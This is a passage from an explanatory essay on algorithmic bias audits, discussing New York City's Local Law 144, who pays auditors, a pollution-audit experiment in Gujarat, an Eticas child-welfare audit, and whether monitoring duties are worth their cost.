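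These numbers are targets, so they don't show how far the gaps fell. The settlement has several features that Local Law 144 lacks, including a numerical limit and a system that corrects disparities while it is running. But it covers only who sees an advertisement, not who gets the home, and only disparities by sex and estimated ethnicity.

The measured improvements in commercial face classifiers and the American health program followed outside research, not a legal duty. Monitoring led Amsterdam to end its welfare pilot but didn't make the old process fairer.

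### Who pays the auditor, and who gets access

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them. An auditor who often publishes bad news may lose customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. Among the audits they collected, Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which it gave a "fail".

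Changing who pays auditors can help. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A bias audit of hiring software involves more judgement than a pollution reading, but a city could copy the arrangement without changing what auditors measure.

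Equality bodies can't investigate a system they don't know about, and Xenidis reports that European governments still lack good public records of the systems they use. More frequent audits won't help these bodies unless they can see the results and the data behind them.

Even a well-run audit may examine too little. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, object that most audits begin after an institution has decided what to predict, so they can certify a bad policy as fair. They want auditors to ask who chose the goal, who controls the system, who gains or loses from it, and who can challenge it. New York's audits, for instance, don't check whether doing well at a game is related to doing well at a job.

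But audits can address such questions. In the child-welfare case, Eticas found that the system predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families, rather than which children were suffering harm, because separation was easier to predict. That audit had broad access, and an international funder had insisted on it. The New York audits are narrow because the city required little of them.

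### Are the duties worth the cost?

The case against Local Law 144 is fairly strong. Employers pay for a report every year, but the students found none with enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Several large companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appear to have posted results from the same underlying analysis of a shared tool, so the public learns little about how each company hires. One employer said it had complied by no longer using its tools for jobs in the city. That may protect applicants from a biased tool, or leave them to be assessed by human recruiters whose decisions no one has to audit.

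Supporters can reply that these criticisms rely on documents the law produced. Many of its faults also look cheap to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive and a standard format, which would have saved them hundreds of hours. Calculating ratios for each job requires records the supplier usually already has, and one supplier could do it for all its customers, though small employers would still have too few applicants for a reliable result. Eticas made a similar argument about cost after thirteen short assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Each one found something to improve, such as the balance between women and men in the training data of a system for Ugandan coffee farmers, and the templates made the next assessment cheaper. However, teams received no certificate or funding for following the advice, so nothing ensured that they would.

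Nobody has published a good estimate of what a monitoring duty costs for each disparity it finds or prevents, so neither side can settle the argument with numbers. Xenidis points out, though, that organisations often buy automated systems to save money, and that the savings look larger if they leave out the cost of testing, trained staff and representative data. If a system is cheaper than the people it replaces only because no one checks it, the cost of checking is a reason to reconsider the system as well as the duty.
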